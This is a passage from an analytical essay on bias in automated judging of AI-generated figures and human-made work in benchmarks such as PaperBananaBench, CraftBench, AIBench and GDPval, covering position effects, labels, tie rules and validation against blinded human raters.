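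The fixed order is a separate problem. In Laurito and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 chose the first film summary in 73% of trials. If a judge with that habit always saw the human diagram first, equally good generated diagrams would score only 27. A habit of choosing the second picture would inflate their score. Zhu and colleagues report no run with the order reversed. The printed prompts are only templates, and code can rearrange the pictures or attach filenames to them, so anyone who reuses the benchmark should log the complete request that reaches the judge.

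The shape filter still has some uses. Without it, a generator would have to fit some very long rows of steps onto too short a canvas, and its score would partly depend on the canvas shapes it offers. The filter also helps when people do the judging, since they don't have to be shown the labels. A researcher who reruns the benchmark with neutral labels can keep the same 292 pairs, and no human diagram will stand out as too wide for a generator to have made.

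### How the rules for ties affect the score

Zhu and colleagues combine the four verdicts on each pair into an overall winner. They consider faithfulness and readability first. A diagram wins overall if it wins both, or wins one and ties the other. If neither diagram wins this way, they apply the same rule to conciseness and aesthetics.

The rule is meant to put faithfulness and readability ahead of conciseness and aesthetics. PaperBanana averaged just below 50 on the first two criteria (45.8 for faithfulness and 51.4 for readability) but still scored 60.2 overall. Much of its lead over the human diagrams therefore probably comes from pairs that tied on those two criteria and were decided by conciseness (80.7) and aesthetics (72.1).

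The readability prompt makes such ties more common by requiring the judge to answer "Both are good" unless one diagram breaks a listed rule, such as the rule against overlapping text, or is dramatically harder to read. This default keeps a mild preference for one layout from deciding the verdict. But it also leaves more pairs to the secondary criteria, where a taste for machine-made polish could matter most. A builder who uses such a rule should report how many overall wins those criteria decided.

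A rule can affect human and AI work differently even when it mentions neither. The aesthetics prompt fails diagrams with a visible background grid and gives the drawing program draw.io as a typical source. Most diagrams with that fault will be human-made. The same prompt approves of clip art and fonts such as Comic Sans, especially in papers about AI agents. PaperBanana's style guide recommends a friendly, cartoonish look for those papers, and PaperBanana's highest score was in the category that includes them. The guide summarises human diagrams, so the prompt may just describe current taste. But the people who built PaperBanana also wrote the rubric, which the human illustrators never saw.

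### Scoring each figure alone

In CraftBench, the benchmark in *CRAFTER*, the judge (Gemini 3.5 Flash) sees one figure at a time, rather than two side by side, and rates several aspects of it from 0 to 10. For figures generated from text, a program computes a weighted average of these ratings, with a weight of 3 for faithfulness to the content and weights between 1 and 1.5 for readability and format. The generated figure wins if its average is more than 0.30 above the human-made figure's, loses if it is more than 0.30 below, and ties otherwise.

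With these weights, one point of faithfulness changes the total by 0.5 to 0.6, enough to turn an exact tie into a win or a loss. One point of readability or format changes it by less than 0.3, which is not enough on its own.

A missing image counts as a loss. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 returned no valid image for 19 of the 279 requests, and excluding them would raise its score from 15.8 to about 17.0. Counting them makes sense for a user who needs a figure, but a refusal is not evidence of how well the model draws.

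Scoring each picture separately removes position effects, because there is no first or second picture. It also keeps the judge from directly contrasting the pictures, for example in shape. Style cues remain, because the judge can still see that a figure is glossy.

An average over many ratings can also hide a preference that a direct comparison brings out. *LiveFigure* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that builds editable figures in PowerPoint. The system averaged 7.89 across nine automated ratings, against 7.87 for Google's Nano Banana image generator. But blinded experts who saw the figures side by side clearly preferred LiveFigure's, with a win rate of 69% in the body of the paper and 60% in its abstract. The two results are not strictly comparable, because the experts weighed accuracy and clarity rather than all nine qualities.

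### Should the prompt warn the judge about AI flaws?

CraftBench tells its judge that one of the two candidate figures is human-made and the other AI-generated, but not which is which. The prompt warns that "AI figures often look glossy yet hide subtle flaws", lists examples such as garbled text and plausible but wrong components, and instructs the judge to search for them. The judge must list the weaknesses it sees before scoring, and look again before giving a 9 or 10.

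There is a good case for such a warning, because telling the judge where to look may correct an error rather than introduce a bias. Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues found that their judge was too lenient about unreadable text and similar defects, and PaperBanana's checking model often misses wrong arrows. A judge that rewards polish without checking the labels will overrate generated figures.

Human-made figures have misspelt labels and missing components too. A judge that treats a figure as human-made has less reason to look for these flaws, so the same flaw may lower a generated figure's score more. The warning also makes each score depend on a guess about who or what made the figure. The judge may inspect a glossy human-made figure more strictly than a plain generated one.

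A builder can ask the judge to look for faults without attributing them to AI. Under PaperBananaBench's faithfulness prompt, despite its labels, a diagram fails if it contains nonsensical text or garbled notation, whoever made it. A prompt could likewise ask the judge to read every label and follow every arrow in both figures, without saying which faults are typical of AI.

An experimenter can test whether a warning affects both sides equally by planting the same flaw in each, for example by replacing one label with nonsense in 50 human and 50 generated figures, and measuring how much each score falls. Suppose the flaw lowers faithfulness scores by 1.5 points for the generated figures and 0.8 for the human ones. That 0.7-point difference changes CraftBench's total by at least 0.35, more than the tie band, so a pair that should tie would become a loss for the generated figure. Repeating the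 test without the warning would show whether the warning caused the difference.

### A neutral prompt

A neutral version of PaperBananaBench's prompts would call the pictures "Diagram A" and "Diagram B" everywhere, including in the reasoning and the verdict. It would apply one list of rules to both and allow ties. A program would record which diagram was which and translate the answers afterwards.

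*VisionArena*, a collection of conversations with vision-language models, includes a benchmark whose judge prompt works much like this. It labels the two answers "Assistant A" and "Assistant B" and offers five verdicts, from A being significantly better, through a tie, to B being significantly better. The judge first writes its own answer and then uses it as a standard for comparing the two candidates. This step is less suitable for comparing models with people, because a model's answer is likely to resemble another model's answer more than a person's. For diagrams, the source text is a safer standard.

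Judges need the option to declare a tie. In *VisionArena*, 37% of 30,000 human votes were ties, about half of them because both answers were bad. A judge that has to pick a winner in such cases must decide on some basis other than quality, possibly style or position. The human voters showed no sign of a position effect, since the first answer won 9,513 times and the second 9,489 times.

The builder should check an automated judge for position effects on the benchmark's own material. The simplest check is to judge every pair in both orders and average the two scores. The generated diagram gets 100 if it wins both times, 75 if it wins once and ties once, and 50 if the winner changes with the order. Fang and colleagues' stricter rule records a tie unless the same side wins in both orders. Under either rule, the builder should report reversals separately from real ties, because many reversals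 mean that the judge is reacting to position.

Judging each of PaperBananaBench's 292 pairs in both orders on all four criteria would take 2,336 verdicts instead of 1,168. If that is too many, randomizing the order of each pair removes the average advantage of either position, although individual verdicts can still depend on the order. Neither method addresses bias from labels, because a diagram called "Human" keeps that name in either position.

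### The same benchmark with a newer judge

*CRAFTER* also reports a rerun of PaperBananaBench under the official protocol, with a newer judge. The scores were much lower than in the original paper:

| Criterion | PaperBanana: original | PaperBanana: rerun | Nano-Banana-Pro alone: original | Nano-Banana-Pro alone: rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 45.8 | 31.34 | 43.0 | 25.43 |
| Conciseness | 80.7 | 52.74 | 43.5 | 36.13 |
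| Readability | 51.4 | 45.03 | 38.5 | 37.16 |
| Aesthetics | 72.1 | 61.30 | 65.5 | 50.52 |
| **Overall** | **60.2** | **35.96** | **43.2** | **22.43** |

Nano-Banana-Pro generated the images in both PaperBanana columns. PaperBanana came out ahead of human illustrators in the original result but well behind them in the rerun.

The judge was not the only thing that changed:

- Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Gemini-3-Pro as the judge.
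- Gemini 3.1 Pro also replaced Gemini-3-Pro inside PaperBanana, for the steps that inspect pictures.
- Both systems drew every diagram again, once per request.
- The image settings may have differed. Zhu and colleagues matched each generated picture to the nearest supported shape, while *CRAFTER* mentions only default settings for generators working alone.
- Google may have updated the hosted image generator between the two runs.

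Chance is not a plausible explanation for the drops of 24 and 21 points in the overall scores, because with 292 pairs the margin of error for a difference between two runs is at most about 8 points. The 21-point drop is more informative because it is for Nano-Banana-Pro working alone, which does not use PaperBanana's other models, so a change in those models cannot explain it. The new judge is the most likely cause, but the image settings and the generator are also possible causes.

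The gap between the two systems hardly changed. PaperBanana's overall odds of a win fell by a factor of 2.7, and the plain generator's by a factor of 2.6. A judge that had become uniformly harsher on generated diagrams would produce this pattern. The close match may be partly luck, since on conciseness the odds fell by a factor of 3.7 for PaperBanana and only 1.4 for the plain generator. Still, the benchmark ranked the two systems in the same order under both judges, although its comparison with people did not hold up.

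Scores from different judges therefore shouldn't be ranked together. Crafter, the drawing system that *CRAFTER* introduces, scored 50.00 on PaperBananaBench with the same image generator. That looks worse than PaperBanana's original 60.2, but Crafter led by 14 points when the same judge scored both.

Changing the baseline model also changes the scores. *VisionArena* reports scores for the same models against two baselines. Against GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o scored 67.7 and an experimental version of Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 66.2. Against the weaker Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4o scored 86.8 and Gemini scored 87.6. The leader changed, though the gap between the two models was within the margin of error in both cases.

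A researcher can isolate the judge's effect by giving the original pictures to the new judge. This requires the benchmark's builder to store every generated picture with the exact prompt and model version. Including a judge that will stay available also helps. *MultiBanana* (2026), a benchmark of pictures generated from several reference images, reports results from commercial judges and from Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which anyone can download and run in the same version years later.

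### Judges from the generator's family, and panels

In the original PaperBananaBench results, Gemini-3-Pro was the judge and also the model that planned, styled and checked PaperBanana's diagrams. Google makes both Gemini and the image generator.

Without the checking step, PaperBanana scored 45.6 overall. One round of checking and redrawing raised the score to 51.8, and three rounds raised it to 60.2. The checks may have corrected real mistakes, but they may also have added features that Gemini, the judge, tends to score highly. People judging blind also preferred PaperBanana's diagrams to the plain generator's, so at least some of the system's advantage is real. Having another company's model judge the drafts from before and after checking would help to show how much of the gain from checking depends on using Gemini as the judge.

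Comparing generators from different companies also hints that Gemini-3-Pro prefers Google's pictures. It gave Google's Nano-Banana-Pro 65.5 for aesthetics and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 only 37.0. But when people ranked figures by these and other generators for their looks in *AIBench* (Liao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-Image-1.5 came first. The two studies used different requests, which could also explain the difference. Labels are not the cause, because both generators' pictures were called "Model".

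The faithfulness gap between the two generators, 43.0 against 4.5, has better support from outside the Gemini family. Liao and colleagues had a Qwen model answer questions about the components in each figure, and it was right 88% of the time for Nano-Banana-Pro's figures and 66% for GPT-Image-1.5's.

Zhu and colleagues compared their judge with two others on 50 cases. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two judges put the cases in the same order and about 0 when their orders are unrelated. For the overall verdicts, tau was 0.55 with Gemini-3-Flash and 0.45 with GPT-5. Their judge, also a Gemini model, agreed more with Gemini-3-Flash than with GPT-5 on every criterion, though only slightly more on readability.

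A correlation like this can't show whether the judge is biased for or against generated work. Suppose one judge gives the generated diagrams 20 wins, 10 ties and 20 losses, for a score of 50. A second judge agrees on the losses but turns every win into a tie and every tie into a loss, for a score of 20. The version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties would still be 0.87. A builder should therefore compare the judges' win rates on the same cases as well as how they rank those cases.

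Averaging scores from several judges, as *MultiBanana* does with Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5, reduces random errors and any preference that only one model family has. It does not remove a preference that all the judges share. In Żatuchin's analysis, all five judges preferred GPT-4's product descriptions to the human ones, so a panel of those five would have given the same verdict and made it look more certain. Reporting each judge's score beside the average at least shows where the judges disagree.

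The rule for combining scores can introduce its own bias. To rate editable versions of figures, *CRAFTER* averages scores from a Gemini model, a GPT-5 model and ByteDance's Doubao. If a judge gives an overall score below 3 out of 10, it rates the figure again, and the higher score counts. This protects against stray low scores but not stray high ones. In a comparison with human work, the rule would help whichever side received more low scores.

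### Adjusting scores for length or format

If a difference between the two sides can't be filtered out or equalised, a builder can estimate its effect from the verdicts and subtract it. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* does this for a benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. It describes the judge's verdict on instruction $x$ with a regression:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = (\theta_m-\theta_b) + \varphi\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta L}{s}\right) + (\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x$$

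Here $p$ is the probability that the judge prefers model $m$'s answer to baseline $b$'s. The first term is the difference in general quality between the two. The second is the effect of length, where $\Delta L$ is the difference in length between the answers and $s$ is the standard deviation of such differences. The tanh function flattens out, so a very large difference in length counts only a little more than a large one. The third term allows for instructions that are harder for one model than the other. Setting the second term to zero gives the win rate the regression predicts for answers of equal length.

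Chatbot Arena's style control follows the same idea, with terms for length, headings, lists and bold text. *VisionArena* applies style control to conversations about pictures, and some models then drop sharply in rank. Neither Zhu and colleagues nor *CRAFTER* reports a similar adjustment for figures, although a builder could adjust for the number of words in each figure or the difference in shape.

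For one model compared with people, a simpler version is enough:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta x$$

Let $x$ be +1 when the generated report is longer than the human one and −1 when it is shorter. Here is an example with 200 invented pairs:

| | Pairs | Generated report wins | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated report is longer | 160 | 75% | 3 to 1 |
| Generated report is shorter | 40 | 50% | 1 to 1 |

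The raw win rate is (160 × 75 + 40 × 50) / 200 = 70. To remove the effect of length, the regression takes the midpoint of the two groups' log odds, which gives odds of √(3 × 1) ≈ 1.73 to 1, or a win rate of 63. Length's effect on the judge's verdicts accounts for the other 7 points, and the regression removes all of it, including any part that is justified.

Now suppose that the generated report is longer in all 200 pairs and wins 75% of them. The second row of the table disappears, and the data show only that $\alpha + \beta = \log 3 \approx 1.10$. The generated reports may be better, with length having no effect ($\alpha = 1.10$, $\beta = 0$), or they may be no better, with length explaining everything ($\alpha = 0$, $\beta = 1.10$). Both explanations fit the verdicts equally well, and collecting more pairs of the same kind would not distinguish between them.

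A regression cannot separate the effect of the maker from the effect of a format that always goes with it. If every human diagram is a vector file and every generated one is a bitmap, or if all the generated diagrams and none of the human ones have a glossy finish, there are no human and generated diagrams with the same format to compare. If maker and format nearly always go together, the estimate is very imprecise. With 160 longer and 40 shorter reports, the adjusted win rate of 63% has a 95% interval from about 55% to 71%. If only 5 of the 200 were shorter and the percentages stayed the same, the interval would run from about 42% to 81%, because the estimate would depend on those five pairs.

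The builder then has to create the missing cases. A generator can write some shorter reports, or an editor can give some human diagrams a glossy finish without changing their content. The judge's verdicts on these pairs provide the comparison that the original material lacked.

### Questions with checkable answers

Liao and colleagues' benchmark, AIBench, avoids most of these problems by asking the judge about a figure's content instead of which figure is better. It has 5,704 multiple-choice questions about what a diagram of each paper's method should show, covering 300 machine-learning and computer-vision papers from 2025. A vision-language model answers the questions from the picture alone, and a figure scores well if the answers match the key.

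To write the questions, Gemini 3 Flash first turned the text of each method into a graph of components, the connections between them and the stages they belong to. It then wrote questions at four levels:

- whether a component appears in the figure
- whether neighbouring components have the right connections
- how the stages fit together
- what the whole system is for

Liao and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash answer the questions from the original figures, and discarded papers with many wrong answers. They also dropped individual questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro got wrong even when given the paper's text. Seven of the researchers then checked what was left, spending about 20 minutes on each paper.

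The model that answers the questions, Qwen3-VL, is given no labels and no second figure. Its answers are marked against a key, so who made the picture is irrelevant to the task. Origin bias is therefore much less likely to affect these scores than a verdict such as "Diagram A is more faithful". Guessing doesn't seem to inflate the scores, since the weakest generator scored only 0.5% on questions about components, far below chance. When three other models answered the questions instead, the scores changed slightly but the ranking of the generators stayed much the same.

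AIBench also scores aesthetics, and there the possibility of a style preference returns. A separate model, UniPercept, rates each figure's looks from 0 to 100, and the overall score is the average of this rating and the four levels:

| | Components | Connections | Stages | Purpose | Aesthetics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 82.7 | 58.0 | 79.6 | 79.1 | 51.1 | 70.1 |
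| Nano-Banana-Pro | 87.8 | 74.8 | 82.7 | 88.5 | 55.0 | 77.8 |

The generated figures beat the human ones in every column, but they aren't necessarily better. The questions come from the text, so a figure that shows everything in the text will do well. Liao and colleagues point out that human authors often leave out components that readers will take for granted. PaperBananaBench can reward the same omission for conciseness. A generator could even gain points by copying the text into the picture. Liao and colleagues suspect that this partly explains the score of one model, Emu3.5, whose figures often contain large amounts of text.

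The questions may also favour Gemini models. A Gemini model selected the parts of each method to ask about, and Nano-Banana-Pro, another Gemini model, may emphasise the same parts. The researchers' checks would catch a wrong question more easily than a biased selection of questions.

Liao and colleagues compared their method, AIBench, with ordinary judging by measuring how well each matched experts' rankings from blind side-by-side comparisons of figures. AIBench's ranking had a correlation of 0.886 with the experts' ranking. The correlation was 0.714 when Gemini 3 Flash compared pairs of figures directly and 0.600 when it scored each figure alone. These results are encouraging for checkable questions and suggest that separate scoring loses some information. But the rankings seem to contain only six entries, the original figures and five generators. Swapping two neighbours in an otherwise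 perfect ranking of six lowers the correlation to 0.943, so the differences between the three methods come from only a few changes in rank.

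## Checking the controls against blinded people

Even after filtering the pairs, matching the formats and writing a neutral prompt, a builder doesn't know whether the judge's verdicts reflect quality. The usual test is to have people judge some of the same pairs and measure how often the judge agrees with them. This can show that the judge's verdicts are nearly random or that it misses faults people notice, but it is a much weaker test for origin bias.

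People can share the judge's bias. In the Queneau experiment by Haverals and Martin, people and models both favoured the version labelled as human, so if both see the labels, they will agree partly because of the labels. Hiding the labels from people helps only if they don't recognise machine-made work by how it looks.

Like a rank correlation, percentage agreement does not show the direction of any bias. If people choose the generated diagram in 50 of 100 pairs and the judge disagrees with them in 20, agreement is 80%, but the judge's win rate for the generated diagrams could be anywhere from 30% to 70%.

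### PaperBananaBench: annotators who knew

Zhu and colleagues checked their judge on 50 randomly chosen cases, half with diagrams generated by PaperBanana and half with diagrams from the plain image generator. Two experienced researchers saw the method text, the caption, the human diagram and the generated one. They applied the judge's rubrics and settled disagreements by discussion. For each case, they chose from "Model wins", "Human wins", "Both are good" and "Both are bad". The researchers must have known which diagram was human, because they could not have chosen between "Model wins" and "Human wins" otherwise.

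Kendall's tau between the judge and the annotators was 0.43 for faithfulness, 0.57 for conciseness, 0.45 for readability, 0.41 for aesthetics and 0.45 overall. To calculate it, a program takes every possible combination of two cases, 1,225 in all, and checks whether the judge and the annotators gave the same case the higher score. The version that allows for ties is

$$\tau_b = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(N-T_J)(N-T_P)}}$$

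where $C$ is the number of combinations that both put in the same order, $D$ the number they put in opposite orders, $N$ the total, and $T_J$ and $T_P$ the numbers that the judge and the people tie. Ties matter here because each case can score only 0, 50 or 100, so each side has to tie at least 392 of the 1,225 combinations.

Zhu and colleagues call these correlations strong, citing a convention that sets the threshold at 0.4. With 50 cases, the margin of error is roughly 0.2, so an overall tau of 0.45 could reflect a true value from about 0.25 to 0.65. The differences between criteria may also be due to chance.

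The annotators' win rates would be more useful, because they would show whether the judge favored PaperBanana more than people did, but the paper doesn't report them. The sample would also have been too small to reliably detect a bias as large as PaperBanana's whole 10-point lead over the human diagrams. If the judge and the annotators chose opposite winners in 30% of pairs, the difference between their win rates would have a margin of error of about 15 points for 50 pairs, and 21 points for the 25 pairs with PaperBanana's diagrams.

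The paper also includes a blind study. Three researchers saw the human diagram, marked as the reference, and two anonymous candidates in random order, one from PaperBanana and one from the plain generator. PaperBanana won 72.7% of these comparisons, tied 20.7% and lost 6.6%. Both candidates were machine-made, so the study can't show how the judge treats machine-made diagrams compared with human ones.

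### CraftBench: a hidden order

The human check in *CRAFTER* compared generated figures with human-made ones. Three graduate students each judged 60 pairs from CraftBench, shown as "Figure A" and "Figure B" in a hidden random order. The automated judge agreed with the students' majority verdict in 72% of cases (Cohen's kappa 0.58).

Kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

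Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both sides kept their overall shares of wins, ties and losses but assigned them at random. The two published figures imply a $p_e$ of about 33%. The judge therefore achieved (0.72 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.58 of the possible improvement over chance.

With 60 cases, the 95% interval is about 59% to 82% for agreement and 0.41 to 0.75 for kappa. The 17 or so disagreements matter more for origin bias. If the judge favored neither side more than people did, the disagreements should split about evenly between the two sides, and only a split at least as uneven as 13 to 4 would be statistically significant. A 13 to 4 split changes the win rate by 7.5 points if every disagreement is between a tie and a win or loss, and by 15 points if every disagreement reverses a win and a loss. A smaller bias could easily go unnoticed. *CRAFTER*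 doesn't report how the disagreements split.

It is also unclear how well the students were blinded. They were told that one figure was drawn by a human and the other by a model, and told to judge only on quality, but nobody asked them to guess which was which.

In some tasks, the input could reveal which figure was human-made. For mask completion, the students saw the original figure with a region painted white, and the rest of that input matches the human figure pixel for pixel. An image generator tends to redraw everything, so a figure that matches the input exactly outside the white region is probably the original. Preserving the input is part of the task, so whoever designs the comparison can't remove this cue without removing something that should count in the judgment.

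### GenFig1: the human figure in a line-up

Guan and colleagues used a larger set of 106 papers and asked people to rank figures instead of comparing them in pairs. The rankers were nine researchers with publications in language processing or computer vision. For each paper, two or three of them read the title, abstract, introduction and caption, then ranked six shuffled figures, five generated and one human-made, with ties allowed.

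The human figures ranked highest by far, averaging 78.7 on a measure that gives 100 for first place, 50 for second, 33 for third and so on. The best generation method averaged 45.3. The researchers' rankings agreed with one another at a tau of 0.50. The automated judge's agreement with the researchers was higher than that for information density (0.71), clarity (0.68) and aesthetics (0.63), but lower for legibility (0.30). A judge can match people better than they match one another because Guan and colleagues averaged the human rankings first, which cancels some individual quirks.

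Including the human figure makes a high tau easier to reach. Six figures form 15 pairs, five of which contain the human figure. If people always ranked the human figure first, a judge that also put it first and ordered the other five at random would average a tau of 5/15 = 0.33 without assessing quality. One of the benchmark's automatic measures, visual similarity to the human original, necessarily ranks that original first, and its tau was 0.36.

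To check for origin bias with these data, a researcher could recalculate tau for the five generated figures alone. If tau stayed high, the judge would be responding to more than origin. The researcher could then compare how often the judge and the people put the human-made figure first, which would show whether the judge overrates it.

### GDPval: expert graders and visible faults

Patwardhan and colleagues ran a much larger blind comparison for GDPval. Each model attempted each of 220 tasks three times, and three experts graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Chance is therefore a small concern. It is harder to tell whether the blinding held, since style may have revealed the source and the paper reports no guesses from the experts about which work was AI-generated.

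Some faults probably also revealed which files came from the model. More than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced contained black squares where characters had failed to display. An expert who saw several such files could learn to recognise them, and would also be right to mark them down. A prompt that told the model to avoid unusual characters and inspect its files removed the squares. The whole prompt raised the share of comparisons that experts decided in the model's favour by 5 points. Better formatting probably explains much of that gain, but experts may also have recognised the model's files less often, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

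GDPval's automated grader had 66% agreement with the experts, compared with 71% between experts. These figures give half credit when one judge calls a tie and the other picks a winner, so a grader that always answered "tie" would score at least 50%. Both kinds of agreement were highest for the weakest models, whose work is easy to tell from a person's and seldom wins. GPT-4o's win rate was 12.5%, so, ignoring ties, a grader that always chose the human work would have agreed with the experts on 87.5% of its comparisons. High agreement on weak models is therefore little evidence that a grader is judging quality, since it could come from recognising the human work.

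Agreement was lower for the more capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues point to self-preference as a likely reason, since the grader is based on GPT-5. They also mention that the grader's software lacks some fonts the professionals used, so some human documents display differently in the grader than they did for the people who made them. This difference is a format cue, and it may also make good work look careless.

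*Joules-to-GDP* reused GDPval's tasks with an automated judge, masking identities and balancing positions. The same program extracted the content and rendered images of both sides' files. Three judge models gave exactly the same verdict on 72.3% to 77.2% of pairs. This agreement was at least as high as that of GDPval's experts, which was calculated with half credit for ties. But models can agree because they all favor machine-made work, so their agreement doesn't replace a comparison with people.

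### Maintainers reviewing code

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers from three open-source projects review 296 AI-written code changes and 47 human-written ones. The changes were for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues with automated tests. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each change into the project. They knew that some changes came from people but not which.

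The maintainers accepted only 68% of the 47 human changes, although the projects had already merged all of them. Without these hidden human items, a reader might have blamed every rejection of AI code on the AI. METR divides each model's acceptance rate by the human rate, so an acceptance rate of 34% becomes an adjusted score of 50%. The adjusted rates were about 24 percentage points below the automated test scores.

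The human baseline comes from only 47 changes, so its 95% interval runs from about 54% to 80%, and the adjusted score for that 34% could be anywhere from 43% to 63%. METR's published intervals omit this uncertainty. METR also warns against reading the study as a fair contest between people and AI, since human developers usually revise their code after feedback and the models had one attempt.

To help hide which changes came from AI, METR deleted leftover debugging files from them, though for the first few it only told the maintainers to ignore the files. It doesn't claim that the maintainers couldn't guess the source, because AI code has a recognisable style and they might have remembered a human change that their project had merged. A maintainer who remembered one would probably have accepted it again. They rejected about a third of the human changes, which suggests that such memories were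 uncommon or had little effect, though the projects' standards may also have changed.

A model's memory of its training data could also blur the difference between human and AI work, because a human fix that the model reproduces from memory will look human to any reviewer. OpenAI has stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified because they increasingly depend on how much of the benchmark a model saw in training.

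Two studies of ordinary code review show that METR had good reason to hide the source. In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026), some maintainers' only stated reason for marking a change as AI slop was that it looked AI-generated, and others refused AI contributions on principle. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers how willingly they would accept changes that had passed the automated tests. For changes that reorganise code without changing its behaviour, 146 reviewers rated the AI version lower than the human one, and 21 rated it higher. But the question about AI always came second and mentioned additional explanation from a human, so the study treats the gap as an upper limit on the effect of authorship. An experiment that compares labels should keep the wording identical and randomise the order.

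### A combined check

None of these checks measures the judge's preferences, its reaction to labels and its ability to recognise the source on the same material. A builder can do so in four steps:

1. Draw pairs at random from the finished benchmark and have people judge them without labels, in random order. Several people should judge each pair.
2. Give the same pairs to the automated judge without labels, with true labels and with swapped labels, changing nothing else.
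3. Ask the people and the judge to guess which side of each pair a person made.
4. Compare the judge's win rate without labels with the people's, calculate the label span, and then compare win rates between pairs with right and wrong guesses.

The judge can see a pair under all three conditions because it keeps no memory between separate requests. People would remember the pair, so a builder who also wants to know how labels affect people needs a separate group for each condition.

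The raters should not have seen the human originals before, which is hard to ensure when experts judge well-known papers in their own field. They also have to do the judging themselves, because if they use a model, the builder is only comparing one automated judge with another. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), a blind comparison of literary excerpts, required a written reason for each choice, screened those reasons for AI-generated text and excluded participants who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison.

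Judges should give their verdicts before they guess the source of each work. The two studies in *Beauty Is Human* used different orders. In the first, participants guessed the source of every work before naming a favourite. The second reanalysed data from people who rated each poem before guessing who wrote it. Even that order gives limited protection, because anyone who has guessed once will probably think about origin when the next poem appears, and the consent page had already said the study was about perceptions of authorship. It is safer to collect all the verdicts first and then show the pairs again for the guesses.

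Here is an example with invented numbers and no ties. A benchmark has 200 pairs. In 100 of them, the generated diagram has a visible fault, such as a garbled label, and in the other 100 it is exactly as good as the human one. The table gives the generated diagrams' win rates:

| | Faulty pairs | Clean pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, no labels | 20 | 50 | 35 |
| Judge, no labels | 30 | 60 | 45 |
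| Judge, true labels | 18 | 43 | 30.5 |
| Judge, swapped labels | 46 | 75 | 60.5 |

Without labels, the judge favors the generated diagrams by 10 points more than people do. Changing the labels moves the judge's result by 30 points, between 30.5 and 60.5. With true labels, the judge is within 4.5 points of the people, so a builder who ran only that condition would see little cause for concern.

The 10-point gap is barely detectable with 200 pairs. If the judge and the people disagree on 30% of them, the margin of error is about 7.6 points. Reducing that margin to 5 points would take about 460 pairs, more than PaperBananaBench contains.

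### Right and wrong guesses

Suppose that the judge in this example guesses the origin correctly in 90 of the faulty pairs, because the faults look machine-made, and in 50 of the clean pairs, which is chance. Its blinding index is (140 − 60) / 200 = 0.40. Its verdicts without labels then divide as follows:

| Judge's guess | Faulty pairs | Clean pairs | Wins for the generated diagram | Win rate |
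|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 90 | 50 | 27 + 30 = 57 of 140 | 41 |
| Wrong | 10 | 50 | 3 + 30 = 33 of 60 | 55 |

In this example, the judge doesn't penalise the generated diagram for being recognisably machine-made. The diagram wins 30% of the faulty pairs and 60% of the clean ones, whether the judge guesses its origin correctly or not. But faults make it both more likely to lose and easier to recognise, so its overall win rate is 14 points higher when the judge mistakes it for human work, which looks like a penalty. GPT-5's black squares could have the same effect in GDPval.

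Comparing right and wrong guesses separately for faulty and clean pairs removes the difference. A builder can do this only for known faults. A person should look for these by checking each diagram against its source text, because the judge may miss the same faults it missed in its verdicts.

Judges' opinion of a work can also influence their guess about who made it. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025) studied Czech readers' reactions to human and AI poems. Readers gave the AI poems a higher average for making sense (2.1, against 1.7 for the human poems). But they gave an average of 2.4 to poems they believed a person had written and 1.3 to poems they attributed to AI. The paper concludes that readers penalise poems they think are AI-generated, but concedes that the direction of the effect is unknown, since readers who liked a poem may have been more inclined to credit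 a person.

A label swap avoids both problems because the experimenter assigns the apparent author, whatever the quality of the work. However, it measures how a stated origin affects the verdicts, and an inferred origin may have a different effect. To test for that, the builder can change a style cue in some artefacts, confirm with blinded people that the quality stayed the same, and see whether both the judge's guesses and its verdicts change. Even then, the verdicts may change because of the style itself rather than the origin it implies, so the result is suggestive at best. The comparison of right and wrong guesses is most useful as a first look at data the builder already has.

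### What a benchmark report should state

Readers can assess a control only if the report describes it in enough detail. The table lists what they need and what the two diagram benchmarks provide:

| A report should state | PaperBananaBench | CraftBench |
|---|---|---|
| Which items the builder removed, how many and why | Reasons and counts by stage, but not how many diagrams were too wide | Reasons for each check, but counts only before and after the final human selection |
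| What the judge saw | Prompts that label the human and generated diagrams | Prompts that mention one human and one AI-generated figure |
| The order of the two sides | Human first in the printed prompt, with no reversed run | Not applicable, since the judge sees one figure at a time |
| How often the judge and people guess the origin | Not reported | Not reported |
| Scores with and without the filter | Not reported | Not reported |
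| What the human raters knew | Which diagram was human | That one of the two was human |
| The judge's and the people's win rates on the same pairs | Not reported | Not reported |

"What the judge saw" should cover the complete request, including filenames, the size and format of the pictures after any conversion, and the exact model version. The guess rate should appear with the number of "don't know" answers. If the judge sees one artefact at a time, there should be separate guess rates for AI-generated and human-made work.

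To report scores without the filter, the builder also has to generate and judge counterparts for the excluded items. For PaperBananaBench, that would mean 749 more diagrams per system, or a random sample of them. Comparing scores with and without the filter doesn't isolate the effect of the cue, because unusually wide diagrams may also be harder to draw. But if the win rate falls on the excluded pairs when the judge compares them and not when blinded people do, greater difficulty is an unlikely explanation.

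The most useful addition would be a file listing the judge's verdict and each person's verdict for every pair and condition. Anyone could then calculate the direction of the disagreements, which can't be determined from a tau of 0.45 or a kappa of 0.58.
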